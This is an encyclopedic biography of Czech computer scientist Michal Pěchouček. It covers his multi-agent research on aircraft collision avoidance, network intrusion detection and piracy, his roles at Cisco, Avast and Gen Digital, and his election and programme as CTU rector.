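# Michal Pěchouček: agent researcher, technology chief of Avast and Gen Digital, rector of the Czech Technical University

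## Education, university posts and honours

Michal Pěchouček, born on 29 June 1972 in Kolín, is a Czech computer scientist and, since 1 February 2026, the rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU). According to his CV, the Czech Technical University's *Michal Pěchouček*, he finished an engineering degree there in 1995 and a master's degree in Edinburgh in 1996, then returned to Prague for a doctorate and joined the staff of CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering (FEE) in 1998. Around 2000 he founded a research group on autonomous software agents, now the faculty's AI Center. In 2009 he co-founded Cognitive Security, which the American network-equipment maker Cisco bought in 2013. He ran Cisco's Prague research centre until 2016, then headed FEE's Department of Computer Science for three years. In 2019 he became chief technology officer of the antivirus company Avast. He kept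 that role when the American firm NortonLifeLock took over Avast in 2022 and became Gen Digital, and left it in 2024. CTU's academic senate elected him rector in October 2025 for a term that runs to 31 January 2030 (Czech Technical University, 2025).

### Agents and multi-agent systems

In his 2009 professorial lecture, *Planning autonomous actions in multi-agent environment*, Pěchouček defined an agent as a program capable of "highly autonomous rational action, aimed at achieving its private objective". An agent decides for itself what to do, unlike an ordinary subroutine, which runs whenever it is called. Another program or a person can ask an agent to change what it is doing but cannot make the change from outside. An agent also reacts in real time to events around it while pursuing its own agenda, and it can reason about other agents well enough to join them in a common task.

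A multi-agent system is a set of such programs without a central controller. Its overall behaviour comes from the agents communicating and negotiating peer to peer.

Josef Tuček reported in *Vědci sledují piráty a teroristy* (2010) that software by Pěchouček and his colleague Vladimír Mařík helped to make Gillette razor blades, and that production lines using such software could reorganise themselves when a part broke down. For example, if each machine on a line has its own agent and one machine stops, its agent asks the others who can take over the work. They accept or refuse according to their own load, and their replies determine the new division of labour, so nobody has to draw up a new master schedule. Pěchouček told Tuček that things get interesting with about five or more elements of differing complexity, when one person could no longer direct them all on the spot.

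Pěchouček conceded in the lecture that the case for agents in factories is fairly weak. A central planner can handle production planning, and the sponsor of his own project in that field had expected one. His team used agents because the problem was not linear, so classical linear programming did not suit it, and because users could not see why randomised methods gave the answers they did. In the end, a central planner solved a simplified version of the problem, and agents then resolved the conflicts. He saw a stronger need for agents where the parties keep information from each other, lose contact, or work against each other.

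### Education

In *Michal Pěchouček*, a January 2011 interview with Radio Prague International, Pěchouček said that his great interest as a child was mathematics and that he preferred abstract reasoning to "touching any hardware". He took his engineering degree at CTU in technical cybernetics, the study of automatic control. He then took an MSc at the University of Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence in knowledge systems, which are programs that reason over stored facts and rules.

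He credited Edinburgh with his choice of career. In a 2011 interview, he said the "really charismatic professors" there had opened his mind to the idea that mathematically hard work could also be widely useful. He gave a grander account in his inaugural speech as rector, which the Czech Technical University (2026) published in March. He recalled dreaming in Edinburgh that AI would fundamentally transform human intellectual capacities and, once back in Czechia, that agents would become the basic building block of software. The 2011 account is probably the better guide to what he thought as a student in 1996, because it is fifteen years closer to the events and because he called the old goal of a complete artificial human mind a cul-de-sac in the same interview.

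Pěchouček appears to have received his doctorate in artificial intelligence and biocybernetics in 1998, the year he joined the faculty's staff. An older CV, which he attached to his professorial lecture, gives that date and lists a Siemens Dissertation Award from the same year. The Czech Technical University's CV dates the doctorate to 1995, which looks like a mistake because that was the year of his engineering degree and a year before his MSc.

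### The research group and his posts at CTU

Sources differ on when the research group began. His CV and the January 2026 notice of his appointment from the Czech Technical University (2026) give the year as 2000. When the Czech Technical University (2026) introduced an interview with him from the magazine *Hrot* that May, it wrote that he had founded the centre "25 years ago", which would make it 2001. The year 2000 is more likely, because the introduction uses a round number while the other two sources state a year. The work had begun by 1999, when he was an investigator on a project for a US Air Force research office.

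The group has also changed its name several times. In an undated author note at openDemocracy, Pěchouček is head of the "Agent Technology Division" of Prague's Gerstner laboratory. By 2005 it was the Agent Technology Group, and by 2008 the Agent Technology Center. It belonged to the Department of Cybernetics until 2011 and then moved to the Department of Computer Science. According to the Czech Technical University's *Rector's Collegium*, the AI Center, as the group is now called, has more than a hundred members and dozens of projects, with funding from the European Union, the US Army and industry. The university calls Pěchouček the centre's founder, but his page on the centre's own site, *Michal Pěchouček*, lists him as "Director and Co-founder".

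He became associate professor of technical cybernetics in 2005 and full professor in 2010. He sat in the faculty's academic senate from 2001 to 2013. In 2016 he became head of the Department of Computer Science and leader of the Research Centre of Informatics, a project with a budget of 500 million Czech crowns, roughly 20 million US dollars at the time. His first attempt to become rector, in 2017, failed. He gave up both leadership posts in 2019, the year he joined Avast. Romana Pikulová, who came to CTU as a project manager for the Research Centre, is now the university's chancellor under him.

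His stays abroad were short. In 2000 he spent four months as a postdoctoral researcher in Calgary, and in 2003 he spent three months as a visiting professor at Binghamton in New York State, where he taught a full course on agents. He later spent two months at Edinburgh's Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute (2006), three at the University of Southern California on a Fulbright scholarship (2011) and two on sabbatical at Berkeley (2018). The AI Center lists him as a visiting professor at the first four, but in his CV he uses that title only for Binghamton.

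Counts of his publications also differ. In his CV he claims more than 300, and the university repeats that figure in his profile as rector, while the AI Center credits him with more than 400 "impacted publications". In Czech usage, an "impacted" publication is usually an article in a journal with an official citation score, but the word cannot have that meaning here because he lists only 36 such articles. He also lists 44 papers at conferences ranked A*, the top grade in the field. The rest are presumably book chapters, papers at smaller conferences and workshops, and similar work.

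His citation counts also depend heavily on the database. As of October 2025 he had 5,985 citations and an h-index of 41 on Google Scholar, meaning 41 papers with at least 41 citations each, but 1,332 citations and an h-index of 19 on the stricter Web of Science. Such gaps are common in computer science, where much of the work appears at conferences that Web of Science covers sparsely. He has also supervised 16 doctoral students who went on to postdoctoral posts, including at MIT, the Technion and Carnegie Mellon.

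### Open Informatics

In the academic year 2009/10 FEE opened Open Informatics, a bachelor's and master's programme in computer science, with Pěchouček as one of its founders. Czech universities mainly taught computer science as a new branch of an existing programme, which limited its quality, according to the Czech Technical University's *About Open Informatics*. The founders designed theirs from scratch, with few compulsory courses, and let students choose about a quarter of the curriculum. They required more mathematics than international standards do. They matched the content to the model curricula of IEEE and ACM, the main professional associations in computing, and to the computer science test of the Graduate Record Examinations, which American universities used in admitting graduate students. Students with the bachelor's degree could then apply for a master's degree anywhere in the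 world.

Selection was the more contentious novelty. The organisers argued in a 2010 grant application, Czech Technical University's *Informace o projektu*, that Prague's technical universities offered nothing aimed at the strongest school-leavers. These students shared classes with average and below-average ones and had few peers to measure themselves against. Many applied instead for more competitive subjects, such as law. Good researchers saw little reason to teach, because weaker students took up time they would rather have given to gifted ones. The programme was meant to bring scientists with foreign experience into the classroom, and the organisers named Pěchouček among them for his time in Edinburgh.

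Czech Technical University gave applicants the same message more plainly in its recruiting slides of early 2010, *Otevřená informatika* ("Open Informatics"). "Open" referred to the choice of courses, and the university warned that the programme was selective and not entirely open to everyone. It also promised courses run by companies such as Google and IBM, and a look at current research, including the agent group's simulations of piracy and of air traffic over the United States.

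Public money for Open Informatics reaches few students. The organisers accepted this but said the programme would serve as a pilot for similar ones elsewhere in CTU. There is little early evidence that it worked. Satisfaction among its bachelor's students was 93 per cent according to the slides, but these were recruiting material, gave no number of respondents and covered students who were in their first year. The grant application included a plan to teach both levels completely in English by 2012/13. The master's programme is available in English, but CTU sends bachelor's applicants who don't speak Czech to a different degree.

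It is hard to tell how much of this was Pěchouček's doing. The slides list eight people as running the programme, including the computer-vision researchers Jiří Matas and Tomáš Svoboda (now CTU's vice-rector for strategy). Until 2019, Pěchouček was the programme's guarantor, the academic responsible for its content and quality.

### Honours and public roles

In 2010 he shared a prize from Czech Head (Česká hlava), a set of annual science awards that began as a private initiative and later gained government backing, though his CV lists no co-winner. Lidovky.cz's *České 'nobelovky' rozdány. Cenu získal i známý virolog Svoboda* (2010) reported that the jury gave the "Invence" prize, for invention, jointly to Mařík and Pěchouček for applications of multi-agent technology and their transfer to industry. It added that the US Air Force, the US Navy and NASA were using the results. Pěchouček was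 more careful two months later, telling Radio Prague International that his group got no feedback from its military sponsors and did not know whether anyone had built a system on its research. Several earlier honours also went to teams. His older CV lists the 2007 main prize of the Engineering Academy of the Czech Republic, for the multi-agent technology AGLOBE, and the award for best industrial and applied paper at the 2006 edition of AAMAS, the main conference on agents.

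In 2015 he appeared on the New Europe 100, a list of innovators from Central and Eastern Europe that Google (2014) had started a year earlier with the *Financial Times*, the International Visegrad Fund and the publisher Res Publica. The list is for people whose ideas spread through digital technology, and scholarship as such counts for little. According to the International Visegrad Fund's *New Europe 100 Challengers*, half of the people listed that year were entrepreneurs and another 32 per cent were activists or politicians. His faculty colleague Martin Rehák was also on the list, as the faculty noted in the Czech Technical University's *New Europe 100 challengers*.

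Prime Minister Petr Fiala presented Pěchouček with the Karel Kramář Medal in December 2023 for merit in science and research, the Czech Technical University (2023) reported. Pěchouček was still CTO of Gen Digital at the time. The medal is the highest award a Czech prime minister gives, and it is not mainly a science prize. Radio Prague International's *Fourteen personalities receive Karel Kramář medal for outstanding services to the state* lists that year's recipients, who included a former speaker of parliament, a former spokesperson of the dissident movement Charter 77 and a sculptor.

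Pěchouček sat on the management committee of AgentLink, a European research network, from 2004 to 2006, where he was responsible for getting industry to adopt agent technology. He was a founding board member of EURAMAS, the European association for multi-agent systems, and served on the board of IFAAMAS, the international federation, from 2012 to 2018.

His public work in Prague has centred on prg.ai, an association he co-founded. His CV of October 2025 lists him as chair of its executive committee. The association's stated aim is to make Prague a European "superhub" for AI, though its work so far has been more modest. It helps host the annual Czech AI Awards, and the prg.ai Minor, which includes courses from Open Informatics, lets students take AI classes at several Prague universities, according to the Czech Technical University's information for applicants.

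Nadace Neuron's *Management board* also lists him as a board member of the Neuron Foundation, a private Czech foundation that supports science, in charge of cooperation between business and research. The entry is undated and covers his career only up to his years with Cisco. By October 2025 he described himself as a former member. He also gives money to One World in Schools, an educational programme of the humanitarian organisation People in Need, and has sat on the editorial board of the daily *Deník N*.

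## Agent research on aircraft, pirates and network attacks

Pěchouček's research in the 2000s aimed mainly to give machines as much freedom to decide as safety allows, and to let them settle conflicts among themselves by negotiation. In 2011 he told Radio Prague International that his group was "motivated by maximising the level of autonomy you can have in robots". His main example was drones, each of which then had its own pilot on the ground. He wanted large numbers of drones to fly without individual pilots, so the group studied how much planning and decision-making could move on board "while still maintaining safety and the purpose of the mission".

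### Planning with and without an opponent

In his 2009 lecture, Pěchouček built multi-agent planning from four components. The first is an ordinary planner, which takes the current situation, a goal and the possible actions, and works out a sequence that reaches the goal. The second is negotiation. The third is what he called acquaintance models, an agent's stored knowledge of what the others can do, how busy they are and how far to trust them. Without these models, agents would have to question each other every time they planned, and the messages would overload the system. The fourth is commitments, in which an agent promises to achieve a goal under certain conditions and on set terms for dropping it. For example, an agent that cannot deliver may have to warn the others, find a substitute or agree a later deadline. This lets the group handle some surprises without making a new plan.

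For two agents, he described a form of negotiation in which each proposes a deal and they take turns to concede. A rule known as the Zeuthen strategy determines who gives way. Each agent works out its willingness to risk a breakdown:

risk = (value to me of my offer − value to me of your offer) ÷ value to me of my offer

The agent with the lower risk concedes. Suppose A's own offer is worth 10 to A and B's offer is worth 6. A would lose 4 of its 10 by accepting B's offer, so its risk is 0.4. If B's own offer is worth 8 to B and A's offer is worth 2, B would lose 6 of its 8, so its risk is 0.75. A concedes because it would lose a smaller share by giving way. The process ends in a deal that neither agent could improve for itself without making the other worse off.

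Three of the components change when there is an opponent. The planner has to search a game tree, which branches over the opponent's possible moves as well as the agent's own. The agent has to negotiate with parties who don't want to cooperate. Acquaintance models become opponent models, which an agent builds by watching its rival. With ten options at every turn, a game tree six turns deep contains a million sequences. Viliam Lisý and others in the group shrank the tree by using the opponent's likely goals to guide the search, which helps only if the agent has identified those goals correctly.

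Pěchouček offered this scheme as an alternative to one by the computer scientist Edmund Durfee, in which agents divide a task, assign the parts, check for conflicts, plan individually and merge their plans. He objected that often no single agent knows enough to divide the task, and that Durfee's scheme did not allow for fast replanning or for opponents. The objection is fair, but his own scheme is closer to a list of tools than to a design. He conceded that nobody had yet worked out a general formal link between commitments and planning, and none of the three applications in his lecture used all four components.

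### AgentFly and the negotiation of flight paths

AgentFly, a system for simulating and controlling aircraft, relied on planning and negotiation. Each aircraft planned its own route without a ground controller and had to keep clear of the others. David Šišlák was the lead author of the main papers on the system, and Pěchouček, as head of the group, was listed last.

*Decentralized Algorithms for Collision Avoidance in Airspace* (Šišlák, Samek and Pěchouček, 2008) describes how the aircraft avoid collisions. Each one sends only the next part of its flight plan to the aircraft within radio range, so as not to reveal its whole mission. It checks the plans it receives against its own for any moment when two aircraft would come too close. If it finds one, both aircraft generate alternatives from seven manoeuvres: turn left, turn right, climb, descend, speed up, slow down or carry on as planned.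 They start with the gentlest version of each.

Each alternative has a utility between 0 and 1, which can reflect distance, fuel or punctuality. The two aircraft consider every pairing of their alternatives and discard any that would cause another collision as early as the one they are trying to avoid. They choose the remaining pairing with the highest total utility. If none remains, they try sharper manoeuvres. The method depends on each aircraft reporting its utilities honestly, because one that understated the utility of its own detour could make the other detour instead.

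The simpler version of AgentFly handles collisions one pair of aircraft at a time. Two aircraft agree on how to avoid each other, all aircraft check for new conflicts, and the next pair begins. Later pairs cannot undo earlier agreements, so a solution that suits two aircraft may leave a third with a long detour.

In the multi-party version, all the aircraft involved look for a joint solution. A coordinator program on board one of them keeps a list of partial solutions and always extends the one that has burdened the group least so far. It takes the earliest collision left in that solution, requests manoeuvres from the two aircraft concerned, and adds the results to its list. If a new route would hit an aircraft outside the group, the coordinator requests that aircraft to join and make room. Each group therefore has a temporary centre, which makes the method less decentralised than the paper's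 title suggests.

Šišlák and colleagues ran each version 900 times in simulation, 50 times for each fleet size from 5 to 90 aircraft. The aircraft all flew across a square at the same altitude, which guaranteed crowding in the middle. No two final flight plans collided in any run. The extra distance added by multi-party negotiation was 50 to 80 per cent of that added by pairwise negotiation.

They also tried two especially hard cases. In one, 13 aircraft flew in an upright wall formation, and another aircraft came head-on at the one in the middle. With pairwise negotiation, a single aircraft had to avoid the whole group, which added 2.843 units to the original plan (the square in the main test was 31 units wide). With multi-party negotiation, the middle aircraft moved aside, let the other through and returned to its place, which added only 0.213 units. In the other case, ten aircraft started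 on a circle and all headed through its centre. The gap was much smaller there, with 1.441 units for multi-party negotiation and 1.963 for pairwise. The thirteenfold difference in the first case is therefore an extreme, and the random runs are a better guide to the usual gain.

Both versions sent about the same amount of data and needed about the same computing time overall, but multi-party negotiation needed several times the peak bandwidth because messages came in bursts while a group was searching. In the worst case, the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the number of collisions. Šišlák and colleagues expected the search to run out of time with hundreds of aircraft and planned to limit group size.

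The tests also assumed that every aircraft could communicate and would cooperate. To avoid aircraft that stay silent, AgentFly uses a cruder method, which predicts where they could go and treats that space as a moving no-fly zone. The system chooses among its methods based on the time left before the collision.

### What the Federal Aviation Administration wanted

The US Air Force paid for the early work on AgentFly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civil air traffic control in the United States, became interested later. Pěchouček said in 2011 that FAA staff had followed the group's defence-funded research and seen a use for it in civil traffic, where better planning could save fuel and time and increase airport capacity.

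According to the Czech Technical University's *AgentFly*, the group used FAA data on a single day's traffic to simulate more than 50,000 flights in US airspace, with about 6,000 aircraft in the air at the peak.

The FAA went on to fund work that had less to do with autonomous aircraft. *AGENTFLY*, a 2012 paper by Šišlák, Volf and colleagues, presented a version that simulated human air traffic controllers. The FAA needed to test new procedures before introducing them, and the most precise tests put real controllers in front of simulated traffic. Testing the whole country this way is impossible because it would take thousands of people, yet a small local delay can spread into congestion across a region.

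The simulated controllers therefore had human limits. Each could watch only part of the radar screen at a time and had limited capacity for seeing, hearing, thinking and acting. If two tasks needed the same capacity, the less urgent one waited. Only one person could speak on a radio channel at a time, and a controller who got no acknowledgement repeated the message. The team checked the simulator on an FAA scenario covering a few neighbouring sectors, using settings from the FAA's experiments with real controllers. For this customer, Pěchouček's idea of aircraft that negotiate their own routes had become a way to study how much work controllers could handle.

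### CAMNEP and false alarms in network security

Martin Rehák led the group's work on network attacks. Its system, CAMNEP, looked for attacks by comparing current traffic with a model of normal traffic, a method called anomaly detection. This method can catch new kinds of attack, but it raises many false alarms. Legitimate traffic so outnumbers attacks that even a low error rate can make a detector hard to use. If 1,000 out of a million connections are malicious and a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, an operator gets almost 10,000 false alarms.

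Rehák, Pěchouček and colleagues (2008) combined four existing detectors in *CAMNEP*. One looked for sudden changes in the number of connections to and from each machine, and another examined the mix of addresses and ports that each machine contacted. The other two predicted the mix and volume of traffic and measured how far the actual traffic differed from the prediction. None of them read message contents, so CAMNEP could also monitor encrypted traffic.

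Averaging the four verdicts would remove some errors, but CAMNEP also added a trust model. The agent behind each detector groups similar connections by its own measure of similarity and keeps a trust score for each group, which it updates with the verdicts of all four detectors. The connections in a real attack usually resemble each other by every measure, so each agent groups them together and that group's score drops. When one detector raises a false alarm, the connections it flags tend to be scattered across the other agents' groups, where normal traffic keeps the scores high. The final verdict is an average of the agents' trust scores.

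In tests, CAMNEP consistently found attacks of more than 400 connections in five minutes, or about 1 per cent of the traffic. It produced half as many false alarms as averaging the detectors' results and found more real attacks. Rehák and colleagues also compared it with an experienced administrator on half an hour of real traffic. CAMNEP did slightly better than the administrator, who needed more than a day, but about half of the 17 reported incidents were false alarms in both cases.

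Undated slides by Rehák, Bartoš and colleagues, *Monitoring sítí pomocí NetFlow dat* ("Monitoring networks with NetFlow data"), give a more dramatic comparison. A single detector raised 300 false alarms. Averaging the detectors' verdicts reduced that to 58, averaging the trust scores reduced it to 15, and a later, self-adjusting version reduced it to 5. All four methods found the same two real attacks, which are too few to show how well any of them detects attacks. Five of the last version's seven alarms were still false, but an operator can check seven alarms, which isn't possible with the single detector's 302.

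Rehák, Staab and colleagues (2009) explained how CAMNEP adjusted itself in *Runtime Monitoring and Dynamic Reconfiguration for Intrusion Detection Systems*. An attack that stands out at night can disappear in daytime traffic, so no fixed setting is best all day. CAMNEP therefore mixed recordings of known attacks and harmless events into the live traffic. It measured how well different ways of combining the detectors distinguished the attacks from the harmless events, then switched to the best one.

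The administrator could also weight these tests by the damage an attacker might do. In one example, taking over a server causes damage of 900 and another threat causes 100. Each of the two ways to take over the server needs three attacks, including a scan of the network for active machines. The formula gives that scan 30 per cent of the total weight. The method assumes that the recordings resemble future attacks, which is doubtful for new kinds of attack.

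In *Adaptive Multiagent System for Network Traffic Monitoring*, Rehák, Pěchouček and colleagues (2009) called the single detectors' error rates too high for most practical uses, but the combined system's rate acceptable. Whether a rate is acceptable depends on who has to read the alarms. In his CTU dissertation, Grill (2016), a co-author of both 2009 papers, was still looking for ways to reduce false alarms, partly with CAMNEP's detectors.

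The US Army funded CAMNEP. According to Masaryk University's *Reflective-Cognitive Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the second phase ran from June 2008 to December 2009, and Pěchouček was responsible for it at CTU. Researchers at Masaryk University in Brno worked on the hardware that collected the traffic data. Pěchouček co-founded Cognitive Security during the second phase.

### Pirates in the Gulf of Aden

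Michal Jakob and Ondřej Vaněk led work on the piracy model, which combined traffic simulation with reasoning about an opponent. In *Agents vs. Pirates* (2012), they and their colleagues simulated about 4,500 merchant ships, up to 20 pirate ships and up to 100 warships, each as a separate agent. To compare ways of protecting shipping, they simulated a year of traffic 100 times for each set-up.

The team tested fixed corridors in the Indian Ocean that would concentrate merchant ships where warships could protect them. With 100 warships on patrol, corridors on all the main routes reduced hijackings from 28.9 to 20.4 a year and made voyages about 2 per cent longer. This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the method used to place the warships ignores the possibility that pirates learn where they are. The team had built a game-theoretic method in which patrols move unpredictably,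 but did not use it in this comparison.

Ships already crossed the Gulf of Aden in groups based on speed. The team calculated that using six well-chosen speeds instead of the existing five would save more than 400 days of sailing a year, worth about 12 million US dollars. Hijackings did not change significantly. Ships are harder to catch when they sail faster, but also harder to protect when they are split into more groups. Jakob and colleagues also found that simple measures often suited shipping better than optimal ones, because they were easier to explain and needed fewer assumptions about how pirates think. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work, including the later journal version, *Agent-based model of maritime traffic in piracy-affected waters* (Vaněk, Jakob and colleagues, 2013).

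### The dispute over military use

By then the American military had supported the group for more than a decade. The CV attached to Pěchouček's lecture lists 17 projects for the US Air Force, Army and Navy, and a contract with the British arms company BAE Systems to test collision avoidance on AgentFly. In the 2011 interview, Radio Prague International asked whether he had qualms about military uses of his research and then whether it could result in people being killed.

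He answered that all of the group's military research was public and unclassified, and that he meant to keep it that way. He thought better technology reduced deaths, especially among civilians, by making weapons more precise. Armies, he said, want to disable an enemy, not to kill as many people as possible.

Openness guards against a university doing secret weapons work, but it has little effect on how armies use the results. Anyone can read a published algorithm, including forces that want to kill civilians, and his claim that "nobody is interested in maximising human lives lost" is too generous to some of them.

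The argument from precision is stronger, but it applies only to the deaths from each attack. If a new weapon halves the deaths per strike but the army strikes three times as often, total deaths rise by half. This is a practical concern because Pěchouček wanted drones to fly "in big numbers", and a drone that doesn't need its own pilot is cheaper to use. Precision also doesn't help if the army has chosen the wrong target.

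That defence is an odd one for this research, because none of the three systems made weapons more accurate. AgentFly kept aircraft apart, CAMNEP looked for intruders and the piracy model protected merchant ships. Pěchouček could have given a better answer by saying so, but it would have been incomplete, because drones that coordinate without a pilot for each one are also useful to attackers. In his lecture he named small combat operations among the natural settings for multi-agent planning, and AgentFly's method for silent aircraft was partly meant for hostile ones.

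The most damaging part of his reply was his admission that the sponsors gave him no feedback. "We haven't a clue," he said of how they had used the results. He therefore had no evidence that the work had saved lives, and his critics had no evidence that it had caused deaths. In the same interview he said that the danger from AI lay in people misusing it. On that view, the most important questions are who uses the research and for what, and he could not answer either of them for his military sponsors.

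## From start-ups to Avast, Gen Digital and the rector's office

Pěchouček's business career and his programme as rector both rest on the view that university research should reach companies, and that a university's leaders should run it with that in mind. He was most specific about this as a candidate for rector. In *Odpovědi Michal Pěchoučka na otázky z akademické obce* ("Answers to questions from the academic community"), Pěchouček (2025) called the number of licences a university sells, and the income from them, the most important measure of applied research, closely followed by research that companies commission and pay for. He did not necessarily count grants for applied research as a sign of quality, because the work they fund may not produce anything a company can use.

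A licence is good evidence that a result is useful, because a company has paid for it. But companies can also read a published paper for free or hire its author, and neither is included in a count of licences. This omission matters at CTU, where, according to Pěchouček, publicly funded open research makes up 90 per cent of the work on AI. He gave that figure in *How a cathedral is built according to Michal Pěchouček, Rector of CTU* (2026), an interview with AutoSAP, the Czech car industry's association.

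### Cognitive Security and Cisco

His own best example of licensing is Cognitive Security, which he founded in 2009 with Martin Rehák, who led the group's research on network attacks. Pěchouček said the company had licensed research results from CTU. He did not say which ones, but the company's product, like the group's CAMNEP system, relied on anomaly detection. He sat on the company's board until Cisco bought it.

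Cisco (2013) announced on 25 February 2013 that it had completed its purchase of Cognitive Security, which then had 28 people. Cisco wanted software that could find attackers who had already got past a customer's outer defences. It gave the example of an employee whose own phone or laptop is infected outside the office. A firewall at the edge of the office network can't help once the employee brings the device inside, but Cognitive Security's software could detect the device's abnormal behaviour and pass the case on for further analysis or blocking. Cisco planned to combine this local view of each customer's network with the threat information it collected worldwide.

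Cisco called the combination of Cognitive Security's software and ordinary security products a "complete detection and mitigation solution", but published no error rates with the announcement. CAMNEP had still raised many false alarms. False alarms are tolerable if a person checks each one, but more of a problem if the network blocks devices automatically, because each may cut off someone who has done nothing wrong.

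Pěchouček founded Cisco's research and development centre in Prague and directed it until 2016. He also worked as a strategist in the office of Cisco's chief technology officer for security. In 2013 the Cisco vice-president Christopher Young visited Prague to launch a joint research programme on cyber security. At the time, CTU listed Pěchouček as Cisco's director of engineering and threat defence and Rehák as a principal engineer. The programme included a call for research proposals, so the sale brought the university more research funding.

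### Other companies and investments

In 2015 Pěchouček co-founded Blindspot Solutions, which developed AI for industry. Ondřej Vaněk, who had worked on the group's piracy model, built up the company, which the consultancy Adastra later bought. Pěchouček's CV dates the sale to 2018, but a university notice from 2019 gives 2017, which is more likely because the notice was written much closer to the event. Vaněk is now back at the Czech Technical University, which reported in June 2026 that he had accepted Pěchouček's invitation to help with its AI strategy.

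AgentFly Technologies was named after the group's air-traffic system and specialised in controlling autonomous aircraft. Pěchouček co-founded the company and sat on its board from 2008 to 2019. His CV from the Czech Technical University lists a buyer for each of the other two companies but not for this one.

He has also invested in other people's companies. Since 2017 he has worked with Evolution Equity Partners, an American venture capital firm focused on cyber security, first as a venture partner and later as a partner. In October 2025 his CV still listed this post and investments in four Czech and British start-ups.

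### Avast

Pěchouček became chief technology officer of Avast on 1 September 2019. Avast (2019) said the appointment would strengthen its research on AI for cyber security. According to CTU's *Michal Pěchouček to become the CTO of Avast* (2019), Avast's new chief executive, Ondřej Vlček, wanted him to lead the core technology and research teams, support the laboratories that track new threats, and build closer ties with universities.

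Those ties already existed, largely thanks to Pěchouček. He had done the most to establish an Avast-named professorship in cyber security at CTU, and earlier in 2019 he had set up a joint laboratory for AI and cyber security with the company's money. He kept his own professorship and continued to run the AI Center. Three other AI scientists moved to Avast with him and continued to teach and advise doctoral students at CTU one day a week.

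He argued that Avast's money would help CTU attract and keep the best people. At first the appointment had the opposite effect, because three leading scientists now spent only a fifth of their working week at the university. Whether CTU gained overall depends on how many researchers the money paid for and whether they would otherwise have gone abroad.

The arrangement also put Pěchouček on both sides of the partnership, as a senior executive of the company that paid for the laboratory and the head of a university group that stood to benefit from it. Somebody else at CTU therefore needed to check whether the university was getting a fair deal. The dual role was not improper in itself, and few people could have connected the company and the university as well.

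His achievements as chief technology officer are hard to judge because company and university accounts of the job describe teams and fields of research but don't connect him with any particular product or discovery.

### Jumpshot

In 2014, five years before Pěchouček joined Avast, its subsidiary Jumpshot began selling the browsing histories of people who used Avast's software. The sales became a scandal in late January 2020, when the news sites Motherboard and PCMag published a joint investigation. Within days, Vlček announced that Avast would close Jumpshot.

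The US Federal Trade Commission announced its case against Avast on 22 February 2024. It alleged that Avast had collected the data through browser extensions and antivirus software, stored it indefinitely, and sold it to more than 100 companies without adequate notice or consent. Avast had told users that its products would protect them from online tracking. The Commission also alleged that Avast had not anonymised the data well enough to prevent buyers from linking it to individuals.

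Avast disputed the allegations but settled, so no court ruled on them. It agreed to pay 16.5 million US dollars and to stop selling or licensing browsing data from its products for advertising. The Commission made the order final in June 2024.

Pěchouček's part in this is unclear. The Commission brought its case against companies, not individual executives. He was chief technology officer for the last five months of Jumpshot's business, and Vlček had mentioned Avast's "big data" teams when describing the job. These facts make it reasonable to ask what he knew about the sales, but they are not evidence that he was involved in them.

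The Jumpshot affair weakens an argument Pěchouček made as a candidate for rector. Asked how he would prevent a repeat of the scandal around his predecessor, he cited his experience in listed companies, where he thought supervision by the stock exchange was the best check on senior managers. Avast's shares were trading in London while Jumpshot was selling the data. Jumpshot harmed users, whereas stock exchange rules mainly protect shareholders.

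### Gen Digital and his departure

NortonLifeLock completed its takeover of Avast in September 2022 and renamed itself Gen Digital that November. Pěchouček kept his title, and his formal duties changed little. He led the teams behind the company's "security engines", the software that detects threats, and was responsible for its research in AI, machine learning and cyber security, according to SXSW's *Michal Pechoucek*, a biography for the American technology and arts festival. The main difference was that he now worked for a larger American group that owned several competing antivirus brands.

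He left in 2024, though Gen's *Michal Pechoucek* still lists him as chief technology officer. He explained why two years later in an interview with the magazine *E15* that the Czech Technical University republished in July 2026. He said he had gradually realised that working with people does more to make society resilient than relying on technology, and that teaching engineers was a way to help the Czech economy. He told AutoSAP that after a life in international companies he had wanted to contribute to his own country.

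These reasons are plausible, but he gave them as rector, and they suit that post. He had also wanted to lead CTU before he joined Avast. In the same interview, he told AutoSAP that he had run for rector once before.

### The elections of 2017 and 2025

His first bid for the rectorship failed in 2017. One of his main proposals from that campaign, a "Fund of the Future", returned in 2025. It would spend part of the state's general research funding for CTU on new research groups and doctoral students.

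The second election came after CTU's academic senate dismissed the rector, Vojtěch Petráček, in May 2025, and people at the university wanted to know how the candidates would restore trust. Pěchouček promised to complete an external forensic audit, publish his pay, and take no other income from the university. He also said that nobody from the previous leadership should run, which would probably have ruled out one of his rivals, the vice-rector Radek Holý. CTU reported that he won in the first round on 22 October with 28 votes, against Holý and Petr Páta, the dean of Pěchouček's faculty.

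His promise about income covers only money from the university, not his investments, which matter more for a rector who wants to create start-ups and bring in venture capital. He would have a conflict of interest if CTU supported a company in which he or his venture capital firm had a stake. Clear rules on when he must step aside would deal with most of the problem.

### The rector's programme

In his manifesto, *Vision for CTU for 2026-2030* (2025), Pěchouček promised "lasting economic independence" for the Czech Technical University. When he was appointed in January 2026, the university quoted him as saying that its main weaknesses were too few citations, low productivity and too many academics who had spent their whole careers in one place. He took office on 1 February.

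His best-known target is to get CTU into the world's top 100 for engineering and technology in the QS subject rankings, where it stood 189th. AutoSAP introduced this as a goal for his four-year term, but he said in the same interview that CTU would "definitely not" be there by then. He has given himself ten years. His model is the Technical University of Dresden, which has a similar communist past and ranked 97th.

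This ranking is one of the more flattering ones for CTU. The university was 416th in the general QS ranking, between 800th and 900th in the Shanghai ranking, and below 1,000th in the Times Higher Education ranking. Pěchouček proposed narrowing the definition of "academics" in the data that CTU reports, because it includes many people whose jobs do not involve research. For example, a university with 50,000 citations and 2,000 academics has 25 citations per academic, but if it reports only 1,000 academics, it has 50. He argued that other universities already count this way, which is a fair reason to do the same, but any resulting rise in the rankings would not mean that CTU's research had improved.

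His plan for new research groups is more substantial. CTU has set aside 50 million crowns, a little over 2 million US dollars, for ten groups led by people who have studied or worked abroad. He told AutoSAP that about a hundred strong candidates were on the shortlist by June 2026. He took the idea partly from Charles University in Prague, which has run a similar scheme for years and won eight European Research Council grants in 2024. Five million crowns per group is modest, so the groups will probably need outside grants to last.

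CTU is also looking for private money to hire more senior people. Brejlová reported in *ČVUT má milion pro špičkové vědce ze zahraničí* that the university has been promised a million dollars, with help from the Bakala Foundation, to attract top scientists from abroad. Pěchouček used to sit on the foundation's board.

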